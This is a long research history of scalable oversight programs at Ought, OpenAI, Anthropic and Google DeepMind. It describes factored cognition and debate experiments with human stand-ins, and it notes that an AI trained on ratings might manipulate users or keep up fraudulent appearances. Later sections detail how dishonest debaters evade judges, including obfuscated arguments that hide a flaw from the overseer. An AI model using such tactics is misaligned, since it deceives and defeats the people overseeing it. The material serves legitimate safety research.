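# What decided the fate of scalable oversight programs at Ought, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

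## Scalable oversight programs and four explanations of what happens to them

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Its methods aim to help a weaker supervisor, usually a person but sometimes a smaller AI model, give reliable feedback on work they could not judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the supervised systems as ones that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task".

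Four organisations ran programs of this kind between 2018 and late 2026. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded Ought as a non-profit to help people think with the aid of machine learning. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published early papers on two of the field's main methods and later dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on supervising AI systems smarter than people. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has published oversight research since 2022. Google DeepMind works on the subject under the name "amplified oversight". Some of these programs ended and others continued, but the reasons are harder to establish.

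### The supervision problem

An engineer at Anthropic who has to approve a change to the company's software is probably reviewing code that Claude wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude authored more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If a change runs to several thousand lines and passes its tests, the engineer can read every line, which takes far longer than Claude took to write them, or approve the change on trust. Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it.

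Public code also shows signs of the strain. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied 2,135 open-source repositories from AI developers and found more code arriving with fewer human review comments per line. More reading would not fully solve the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who look only at an agent's outputs cannot reliably catch its errors.

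The engineer's verdict matters beyond this one change, because developers train models on human judgments of the models' work. If reviewers approve code that only looks right, training rewards models for writing it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of an AI that maximises user-reported satisfaction. Such an AI might learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

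Length alone does not create the problem. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. It came as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody has to read them all to accept the result. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran all 175,187 files through Lean's kernel, the program that does the checking, and then checked everything the theorems depend on with a second kernel that other programmers had written independently. Neither found an error. People still had to confirm that the formal statements say what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, which is a far smaller job. (They do not thereby understand the proof. As Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis,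 checked in Lean*, the checks establish that the code proves the statement without explaining how.)

Most software has nothing like that kernel. Tests cover the failures that somebody thought of, and someone still has to judge whether a change does what the company wanted. Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by where their training signal can come from. An algorithm can supply it for a game of Go, and a human can supply it for good driving. Economic policy and the security of a large computer network are "beyond human scale", meaning that no single person can do the task or understand it well enough to grade someone else's attempt. Overseeing a codebase that grows faster than its owners can read it is getting closer to this third kind of task.

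### Factored cognition, iterated amplification, debate and sandwiching

Factored cognition means solving a hard task by splitting it into small pieces, each handled by someone who sees little of the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question about an unfamiliar branch of physics, which is too little time to learn the subject. They can, however, hand out up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes of their own. Each copy can also use 100 copies, which makes 10,000 in the second layer, and so on. The question is what such a tree of helpers could and could not work out. A variant called factored evaluation splits up the work of checking an answer instead of producing it. In the codebase case, one reviewer might decide only whether a certain function can ever return an empty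 list, without knowing what the program is for.

Iterated amplification turns the tree into a training method. A person H receives a question Q, breaks it into subquestions, puts each one to a copy of the current model X, and composes an answer A from the replies. Christiano and colleagues call this team of one person and several copies Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X). X then trains on the pairs (Q, A), so that it learns to give directly the answers that took the team several steps. Copies of the improved X join the next team, which can handle harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The method works only if Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) is better than X alone, because otherwise X has nothing to learn from the team's answers.

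The 2018 test of the method used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-coded program in the role of H. It went well, and the system needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. But Christiano and colleagues said plainly that the test did not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. This was the assumption most in doubt, and the test could not check it because a program had replaced the person.

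In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the rules in *AI safety via debate*. Both systems see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and the method depends on the claim that in it "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Their example of counting prime numbers shows why that might be true. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below a billion, and the judge can test one number but cannot count them all. Alice, the first debater, gives a total for the whole range and another for its lower half. If her overall total is false, her figure for at least one half must also be false, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number,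 which the judge can test. The judge can therefore catch a false total with some addition and subtraction and one primality check.

Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H now stand for a judge with limited computing time and q for a question. A judge working alone can settle H(q). A judge who checks one system's answer x can settle ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some answer satisfies the judge. Adding an opponent who makes an objection y changes the formula to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some answer survives every objection. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy.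 Real models do not play perfectly, and experiments are needed to find out how well people judge debates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more everyday example, in which an AI drafts a contract of several thousand pages and a second AI only has to point to the few lines that contain a flaw.

Sandwiching is a way to test scalable oversight methods. It is hard to judge how well people supervise a superhuman system, because nobody can check its answers. Researchers therefore choose a task on which the model outperforms its supervisors but experts can still check the result. The non-expert supervisors try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and experts grade it only at the end. Bowman and colleagues give the example of people without clinical training trying to get a language model to give only appropriate medical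 advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. They also ran a small trial on multiple-choice questions, in which people chatting with an unreliable assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone.

### The team, the method and the question

A program here means a team with a budget that pursues a line of research. It can close while researchers elsewhere keep using its method, and they may keep working on the underlying question even after the method falls out of favour. Accounts of "the end of debate at OpenAI" or "the end of Superalignment" are easy to misread without distinguishing the program, the method and the question.

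Debate is the clearest example of a method that outlived its first team, and at least two other organizations have since worked on it. In 2018 its three authors all listed OpenAI as their affiliation. By November 2023 one of them, Geoffrey Irving, was at Google DeepMind. The original theory had a weakness, which was that it assumed the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), written at Google DeepMind, reduced this to a polynomial number. Part of the work behind *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) was done at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

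The research question has proved even more durable. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) still asks whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists scalable oversight among its subjects, with better debate protocols as one research frontier. But researchers can also lose interest in a question. *Safetywashing* (2024) includes, among arguments it labels dubious, the argument that lie detectors and anomaly detectors could do much of the same job as scalable oversight.

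Survival in the literature is an easy standard to meet, though. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a frontier AI company uses these protocols in production. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank debate against its rivals for working agents.

### Four explanations and what they predict

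The most flattering explanation is that a company or non-profit stops one line of oversight research and keeps another because of experimental evidence. If this is correct, the decision follows a result, and the people who made the decision cite that result. A disappointing experiment that appears a year after a team has closed cannot explain the closure. The kind of evidence people cite also matters. Shah and colleagues planned to concentrate on debate because of its "compelling theoretical properties" and because language models now allow some practical study of it. These reasons come from research, but they depend more on theory than on any experiment.

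According to the personnel explanation, work stops when its leaders leave and restarts where they arrive. Irving's move from OpenAI to Google DeepMind fits this pattern. But a departure may be a symptom of other problems, because researchers also leave when their budget shrinks or they lose faith in a method, and the sequence of events looks the same from outside. If the colleagues who stay still have money and reasonable results, and the work stops anyway, the leader probably mattered.

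If commercial priorities and money decided a program's fate, staff and computing power should have moved toward products. Evidence on this prediction is the hardest to interpret, because oversight research can itself improve products. A company that learns to give better feedback on difficult work can train a more useful model. *Safetywashing* includes the blunter claim that scalable oversight is generic late-stage work on capabilities, and the Singapore Consensus warns that the techniques could help developers build systems beyond what people can reliably monitor. Commercial pressure might therefore protect the parts of a program that help to train a saleable model and take resources from the rest. A move toward products also does not prove a commercial motive. Ought came to call itself a "product-driven research lab" and presented building products as one of the best ways to affect AI safety.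 It had planned to build a platform for answering open-ended questions since at least *What we do and why* (2019), when its daily work was still experiments with human participants.

The last explanation is a change in timelines, meaning beliefs about how many years remain before AI of a given power exists. Someone who expects thirty years can choose a slow method with strong guarantees, while someone who expects five will want a method that works on today's models, or will try to get AI systems to do the safety research themselves. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and they say this is why they favour "anytime" measures, which developers could quickly add to current training. They contrast their approach with that of OpenAI, which focused on automating alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Because short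 timelines can justify quite different programs, it is too easy to use them to explain a decision after the event. The explanation is convincing only where people stated their timelines before the decision and tied the decision to them.

### How far the record can settle the matter

The four organisations are a small sample, and they are not independent of one another. Paul Christiano co-wrote both of the 2018 OpenAI papers, on amplification and on debate. He was also a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $525,000 grant to Ought, and he made a further grant to Ought himself. Dario Amodei co-wrote both OpenAI papers too, and later co-wrote Anthropic's 2022 study. When so few people supply the ideas and some of the money, one person's change of mind can look like a trend across several institutions.

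The causes also tend to occur together. A much stronger language model makes new experiments possible and gives a company something to sell. It may also lead the company's researchers to expect advanced AI sooner and bring them job offers from elsewhere. If a team changes course six months later, the timing is consistent with all four explanations.

Companies seldom publish their budgets, computing allocations or internal arguments. Participants' later accounts are slanted, since people who left have reasons to stress broken promises and people who stayed have reasons to stress the science. Reasons written down before or during a decision therefore deserve more weight than reasons offered later, and both deserve more than inferences from staff moves. Sometimes only inference is available. When Owain Evans posted a notice of Ought's experiments of January 2020, a reader asked whether that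 was the final update, since Ought had talked about further experiments and then seemed to have reported none. Such silence could mean a failed experiment, a lost researcher, a new product or a new view of the future.

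## Ought's experiments with people who see only part of a problem, 2018–2020

Ought went silent after January 2020, following a little over a year of experiments in which people played the part of future AI systems. None of the results settled whether factored cognition works, and no single one was bad enough to explain why the experiments stopped. Ought spent much of its effort looking for an experiment that would give an informative result.

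### People as stand-ins for AI

Ought tested factored cognition with people because the AI models of 2019 could not split up hard questions and check each other's work. It planned to automate people's roles as models improved. To find out how far off the models were, Ought experimented with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released that year. One system used GPT-2 to break up questions such as which of an actor's films runs for 113 minutes, looked up the parts on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On estimation problems, such as how many cells there are in a frog, GPT-2's breakdown matched a person's only 15% of the time.

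Experiments with people make sense only if their lessons carry over to machines. Stuhlmüller argued in a 2019 talk that many of them would. Suppose a patient deciding whether to have laser eye surgery consults an expert, either a doctor or an AI model, who cares only about the score the patient gives the answer. The problem is to arrange questions and rewards so that this expert is as helpful as one who cares about the patient. Because the problem is the same for a doctor and a model, experiments with people can help solve it. Stuhlmüller also thought that researchers would eventually have to assume more about their experts than that they care only about their score. Some problems also come from the way machine learning systems are trained, and experiments with people can't reproduce those.

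### Factored generation, 2018

By mid-2018 Ought had done only informal tests with one user at a time. Ought's *Progress update* (December 2018) covers the first experiments in which several people worked on one problem. They used Mosaic, a web app that Ought built for passing questions and subquestions between users.

Ought held seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. They mostly worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, and in most sessions each person had 90 seconds per piece of work. Ought reported that a question one reader could answer in five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. The time limit also made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how many characters each person could read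 and write. To save time, it added "oracles", participants with full background information who answered the least interesting subquestions directly. Ought concluded that factored cognition looked "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

In a second set of experiments, Ought dropped the tree of questions. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how 103 programmers volunteered to work on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each player had ten minutes and then left notes and code for the next. The players worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 problems and solving four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody could find in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening ten-page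 documents full of earlier attempts, with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading.

It is hard to say what these poor results are evidence against. Ought noted that some of the players could not have solved the puzzles alone either. Most had little practice at working in relay, and they spread out over so many problems that only 25 had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber, who led the project, later wrote of the larger scientific question, "I don't think there's much to conclude".

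### The switch to factored evaluation

In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation, its name for producing answers by decomposition, to factored evaluation. Ought's own illustration is a sentence whose nouns someone has to list. In factored generation, the participants make the list. In factored evaluation they get two candidate answers, "dog" and "cat", and decide which is better. Ought gave four reasons for the change:

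- If experts can already answer a question well, rebuilding their ability out of small pieces is a waste. The same goes for AI models trained in the ordinary way, as long as somebody can judge what they produce.
- Checking is often easier than doing. A finished Sudoku is quick to verify and slow to solve.
- Factored generation needs extremely large trees of work for any task of interesting complexity. Ought could shrink the trees by letting oracles answer for whole branches, and by letting adversaries pick which branches to open, with a win for any adversary who found a case where decomposition failed. But an experiment with oracles and adversaries is already close to factored evaluation.
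- Demonstrations are not enough to train a model that cannot copy them exactly. They show the model good work without telling it which of two imperfect attempts is better. Factored evaluation makes that comparison, and a developer can use the result as a reward.

All four are research reasons, and Ought published them in the same year as the switch. Only the reason about tree size came from its own experiments, and it did not hold up for long, because the trees in factored evaluation soon grew just as unmanageable. The reason about training seems the strongest, since it would apply whatever the participants did. Ought did not abandon generation for good, and expected that working systems would probably combine it with evaluation.

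### The judge with 650 characters

The new experiments began as a game in which a judge must answer a question, such as what a reviewer in the music magazine Pitchfork thinks of an album. The judge can read at most 650 characters of the review, never the whole text. Two experts have read all of it. One gives an honest answer, and the other gives a wrong answer meant to sound plausible. The judge does not know which expert is which, and may ask them up to six questions before choosing an answer. The judge can rely only on quotations, because the experts cannot lie about what a quotation says or where in the text it comes from.

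The game is recursive because the judge cannot simply trust the replies. Each of the six questions again gets an honest answer and a malicious one, and a different judge chooses between them under the same rules. That judge may also ask questions, which go to further judges. A branch ends when a judge picks an answer without asking anything.

Stuhlmüller worked through an example with a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. Asked whether the plan could have worked, one expert says that the approach had fundamental problems, and the other says that it would have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. A judge who knows nothing about the project cannot choose between these answers, so the judge asks for arguments and learns that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat from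 the material. The experts also disagree about whether this is a strong argument. Several steps down, another judge has to decide only whether the programme's makers doubted that the idea would work at full scale. One expert offers a quotation about the material being bulletproof. The other quotes a passage saying that the makers built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build a carrier. The judge can easily choose between these without knowing anything about ships or the war.

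The hope is that a false answer at the top needs more false answers to support it, until a quotation contradicts one of them. Debate rests on a similar hope, but there the judge normally sees the whole exchange. Ought had taken about six months to arrive at this set-up. At the time of the talk, Stuhlmüller hoped to have "relatively conclusive evidence" within the next year or so on whether it could work for limited kinds of question.

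Later in 2019 Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, even for reading comprehension. One obstacle was the size of the trees. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without answering the question at the top. The rules allowed much larger trees. If every judge used all six questions, the first three layers below the top would hold 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 subquestions. An unfinished tree is useless as evidence because it doesn't show whether the judge would have picked the honest answer. Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree to explore a single path down the tree and each yields to the other on everything else. The prime-counting debate keeps its argument short in the same way.

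Ought had also expected good questioning strategies to emerge as people tried to win. Some participants asked both experts what procedure the judge should use to choose between them, and then followed it. Others asked the experts how likely each answer was to be right and which parts of it might mislead. But many strategies suited only the rules of this game and the habits of Pitchfork reviewers, and Ought wanted ones that would carry over to open-ended questions. It concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, would have to work on the problem full-time.

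Even skilled participants sometimes misread a text or picked the wrong answer by accident, and one such mistake could let the malicious expert win. Ought's remedy was to give the same subtask to several people and combine their verdicts, which it called ensembling. This multiplies the work in trees that were already too big to finish.

Ought therefore decided to devise strategies in-house and test them on much smaller trees. Its researcher William Saunders had already suggested having the experts write out a complete argument in a standard layered format before anyone judged it. The January 2020 experiment was close to that idea.

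### Arguments about film reviews

Ought published the new experiment as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a randomly chosen review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a "root claim" about it that the expert considered either at least 90% or at most 10% likely to be true. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then wrote subclaims supporting the root claim and picked quotations from the review to support each subclaim. A different expert, who had also read the review, rebutted every step, using only quotations.

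Each of these claim trees came in three versions. At depth 0, a judge saw only the root claim. At depth 1, the judge also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims linked the root claim to the quotations, and each judge saw only one step. Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the root claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were.

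At least four people judged each step that Ought analysed. Ought took a chosen percentile of the probabilities they gave (the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for instance, is 17.5%) and counted the step as valid if the result was above a threshold. Under a weakest-link rule, the claim at the root of the tree counted as true only if every step was valid. This rule suits the purpose because an argument for a false claim should have a bad step somewhere, but each extra step gives the judges another chance to reject a sound argument by mistake.

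Ought built 51 trees and had enough judgments to analyse 49, of which 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. It collected 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2, where trees averaged 4.2 steps. The depth-0 judgments served as a control. Judges who saw only the root claim gave a median probability of 50% to both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right. They could not guess the answers from the wording of the claims, so any success at the other depths had to come from the arguments.

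| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted (true positives) | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected (false negatives) | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted (false positives) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected (true negatives) | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Accuracy (correct verdicts among all verdicts) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall (true claims that the procedure accepted) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
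| Precision (accepted claims that were true) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

(The columns for depths 0 and 1 add up to all 51 trees, and only the depth-2 column adds up to 49.)

At depth 2 the procedure accepted 11 claims, and 10 of them were true, so its precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) was 10/11, or 0.91. But it accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims, so its recall (the share of true claims that are accepted) was 0.42. It classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly, including 24 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 0.69. Calling every claim false would have given an accuracy of 25/49, or 0.51.

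Ought cared most about precision, since a false positive means that a bad argument has got past the judges. By that measure the result looks good, with one error in 11 accepted claims. But a rejection was weak evidence that a claim was false. Of the 38 claims that the procedure rejected, 14 were true, so a developer who used these verdicts to train a model would penalise more than half of its good answers.

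### Why the result was fragile

These are the best figures Ought could get from its data. After seeing the judgments, it chose the percentile and the threshold separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. It had set a threshold beforehand but decided that the set-up had changed too much for that threshold to be useful. This kind of fitting can inflate the figures. In the depth-0 column, judges who had seen no evidence reached a precision of 1.0 because one setting happened to accept two true claims and no false ones.

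The most accurate setting at depth 2 was the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23%. With seven or eight judgments per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest judgment. An average tree collected about 32 judgments, so a single very sceptical judge could be enough to make it fail. Accuracy was lower at other settings. It was 0.67 for the same percentile with a threshold of 29%, 0.59 for the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, and 0.55 for the median with a threshold of 75%, which was no better than the judges who had seen only the claim. Precision fell to 0.60 at the last two settings.

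The underlying problem was that judges who looked at the same step disagreed widely. They also tended to believe the claims, and the average probability was usually above 50% even for claims that the experts had written to be false. One pattern favours the method. Ought took the 25th percentile of the judgments for each step and looked for trees whose weakest step fell below 25%. It found nine such trees among the false claims and one among the true claims, so people who saw one step of an argument could sometimes tell that something was wrong with it. In the other 16 trees for false claims, no step fell that low.

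Ought reviewed the errors made using the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold, and counted nine false positives and 12 false negatives. These counts imply an accuracy of 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 Ought reported for the same setting. In eight of the nine false positives, judges had failed to notice that part of a claim had no evidence. In one tree, the claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but the excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history. The rebutting expert could see the gap but had no way to point it out, because no quotation from the review could show that something was missing.

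Other errors came from the limit on context. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, as a reader of the whole review would gather from details such as one character's college degree. Ought described such cases as ones where the false claim has a probability above 0.6 given only the short quotation, but below 0.1 given the full text as well. The correcting details may be scattered over 5,000 characters, while a rebuttal was limited to 200. Short quotations could also fail to support true claims. A reviewer can spend two paragraphs making a film sound avant-garde without ever using the word, and no short quotation will convey this. Such indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the 12 false negatives, while mistakes by the experts who built the trees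 contributed to eight.

### What the data could say about factored cognition

The premise of factored cognition is that more layers will let limited judges handle harder questions, so the most important comparison is between depth 1 and depth 2. The experiment provided almost no evidence on this. Judges gave 33 correct verdicts out of 51 at depth 1 (0.65) and 34 out of 49 at depth 2 (0.69), and Ought said its results did not show whether the two depths differed significantly. Depth 2 also had a small unfair advantage, because the judges of its top step could read up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, while depth-1 judges got 200 of each.

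The scores also can't be generalized to all claims. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. They wrote both the claims and the arguments, and were instructed to pick claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. Many judges also saw more than one step of the same tree, although Ought asked them about this and threw out judgments that it might have affected.

The results were also weak evidence against factored cognition. The trees had at most two layers, whereas Ought's original thought experiment involved thousands of helpers, and unclear instructions or the rule about rebuttals could explain many of the errors. Probably no score would have persuaded a supporter to give up the idea. The judges also lacked only a page of text that they could easily have understood, whereas a person supervising a superhuman system may be unable to follow its work at all. Stuhlmüller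 had talked about widening the gap by using experts who had read a whole book, or by pairing physicists with judges who knew no physics, but the January experiment still used short reviews.

There was money for another round. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* lists two later grants, of $1,000,000 over two years in 2019 and $1,593,333 in 2020. And before it turned to building Elicit, its research assistant, Ought had set out in some detail what a better experiment would need:

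- Write the root claims independently of the trees, and check whether experts argue less well for false claims than for true ones.
- Fix the percentile, the threshold and the number of judgments per step before collecting any data.
- Give judges the same amount of text at every step and every depth.
- Let a rebuttal be a claim, with quotations and a rebuttal of its own, so that an expert can say what is missing.
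- Make the task clearer so that judges disagree less, perhaps starting with arguments about arithmetic.
- Recruit more participants, so that fewer of them see several steps of one tree.
- Show that depth 2 clearly beats depth 1, or compare depths that lie further apart.

Ought's longer-term goal was a depth-5 tree that could reliably settle more claims than a depth-2 tree, using whole collections of books instead of single-page reviews.

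## OpenAI's debate research and the flaw it found, 2018–2021

While Ought's judges were reading excerpts from music and film reviews, a team at OpenAI was also using people in place of future AI systems. The team tested debate instead of factored evaluation, and used physics puzzles instead of reviews. Its experiments gave a specific reason to expect debate to fail on many hard questions, whereas Ought's never gave such a reason for factored evaluation. But the project's two senior researchers also left OpenAI, one before the team published this result and the other within weeks afterwards, so the result alone may not explain why the program ended.

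### The promise of 2018

Irving and colleagues claimed that a lie is harder to keep up than to refute, and illustrated this with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. A judge who stopped there would pick Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater gives the best available reply to the last statement instead of listing everything that matters about the two places, so the debate follows a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both sides play well, the result of that line is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't assess the moves of two Go professionals can still learn which is stronger by watching who wins.

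The analogy with complexity theory suggested that such debates could settle questions whose full justification no judge could read. But the proof behind it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and this assumption later caused the most trouble.

The proposal included one small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Two search programs then saw the whole image. Each committed to a digit, one true and one false, and they took turns revealing real pixels of their choice. The true digit won for 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of debate because the judge had to compare only two digits instead of ten, although the liar could try all nine wrong digits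 and won if any of them worked. Debate still helped, but by a smaller margin, when the liar did not have to commit to a digit and the judge considered all ten. The honest side then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

This test involved no language and no human judge. Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to the judge. They found it "extremely difficult to lie" in this game, but they played it only informally. They worried that human judges might stick to what they already believed or lose track of a long debate.

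In *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) presented debate as work of the Reflection team, one of the company's four safety subteams. He guessed that debate could align much stronger systems if the judge was above some threshold of reasoning and morality, but would get nowhere or end in disaster if the judge was below it. Humans seemed to him to be near that threshold, and OpenAI was trying to hire social scientists to study how real people judge.

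### Icebergs and evasive debaters

Irving hired Beth Barnes, who had been research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist, and she ran experiments with human debaters. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe the work of the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a problem debated it before a judge who did not. One always defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.)

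The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, after reading for at most ten minutes. It had first planned to test whether debates beat a single explanation by a statistically significant margin. It switched to the 90% target because a small improvement would not show that honesty had a systematic advantage, and because the team could quickly tell that a debate format had failed if it fell well short of 90%.

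In the earliest debates, the two sides exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to crowd workers, who tended to rush. Even smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand a question, answered it with another question, or kept repeating the most persuasive part of their case.

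The team therefore required each side to support its answer with two to four claims, all within 250 characters, and then to object to the other side's claims. The debate restarted from one disputed objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute, much as the prime-counting debate is decided on a single number.

But claims this short are ambiguous. In one debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it spill, but that displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning of "the iceberg" suited the step under attack, and the character limit left the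 honest side too little room to explain the trick to someone who knew no physics.

The team fixed this flaw with cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. Because the copy has no information about which step is under attack, it can't tailor its answer. If it always says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it always says "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Saving a copy is easy with an AI model but impossible with a person, so for human debaters the team proposed using a teammate who would see the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answer for the debater. In the complexity analogy,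 cross-examination extended debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that is probably much larger.

The team went on testing in 2020. William Saunders, who had worked on Ought's experiments, built its web interface. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, listed further problems and repairs that December:

- A debater could make claims that were all true but misleading together. The team let the opponent attack the step from the claims to the answer.
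- A dishonest debater could steer back to the same question for ever and avoid losing. The team made debaters pay a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next, which is worthwhile only for someone who expects to expose an error there.
- Overconfidence paid. If the honest estimate of something is 98% and the liar says 99.99%, the liar looks better 98% of the time. The team replaced wins and losses with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.
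- Many crowd workers judged carelessly. The team accepted only those who passed a short reasoning test and also got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they were attentive but still needed the debate.

### The obfuscated argument problem

Barnes had run into a harder problem in 2019, while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet went farther. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because it seemed to allow a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the mistake when she played the honest debater. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if nobody could find a flaw in it.

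An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can locate the flaw. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a large number that is the product of two primes nobody has been able to find. The honest debater says that the number has smaller prime factors, and cites a test that detects this without finding them, along with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest debater's proof contains a mistake that is too hard to find.

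Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular case would defeat debate, since a judge might learn that factoring is hard and checking a short proof is not. They worried more about a general method for defending a false answer F. The debater picks a related statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both A and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and neither looks worse than the other. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, with a new 50% statement. This gives four claims, one of them false, then eight, and after seven rounds 128, each with less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

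An honest debater can have good reason to doubt an opponent's long argument without being able to name one step that is probably wrong. Suppose an argument of 100 steps fails if any step is false, and each step looks 99% likely. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. An obfuscated argument is worse because its steps are not independent. If the debater knows that exactly one of the 100 steps is false but has no idea which, each step is still 99% likely, yet the probability that all of them hold is zero.

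The judge can't make much use of this knowledge. Checking ten steps at random finds the flaw only one time in ten, so finding none is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help either, because the honest debater has to guess which half contains the flaw. About seven guesses in a row must be right, which happens in fewer than one in a hundred debates.

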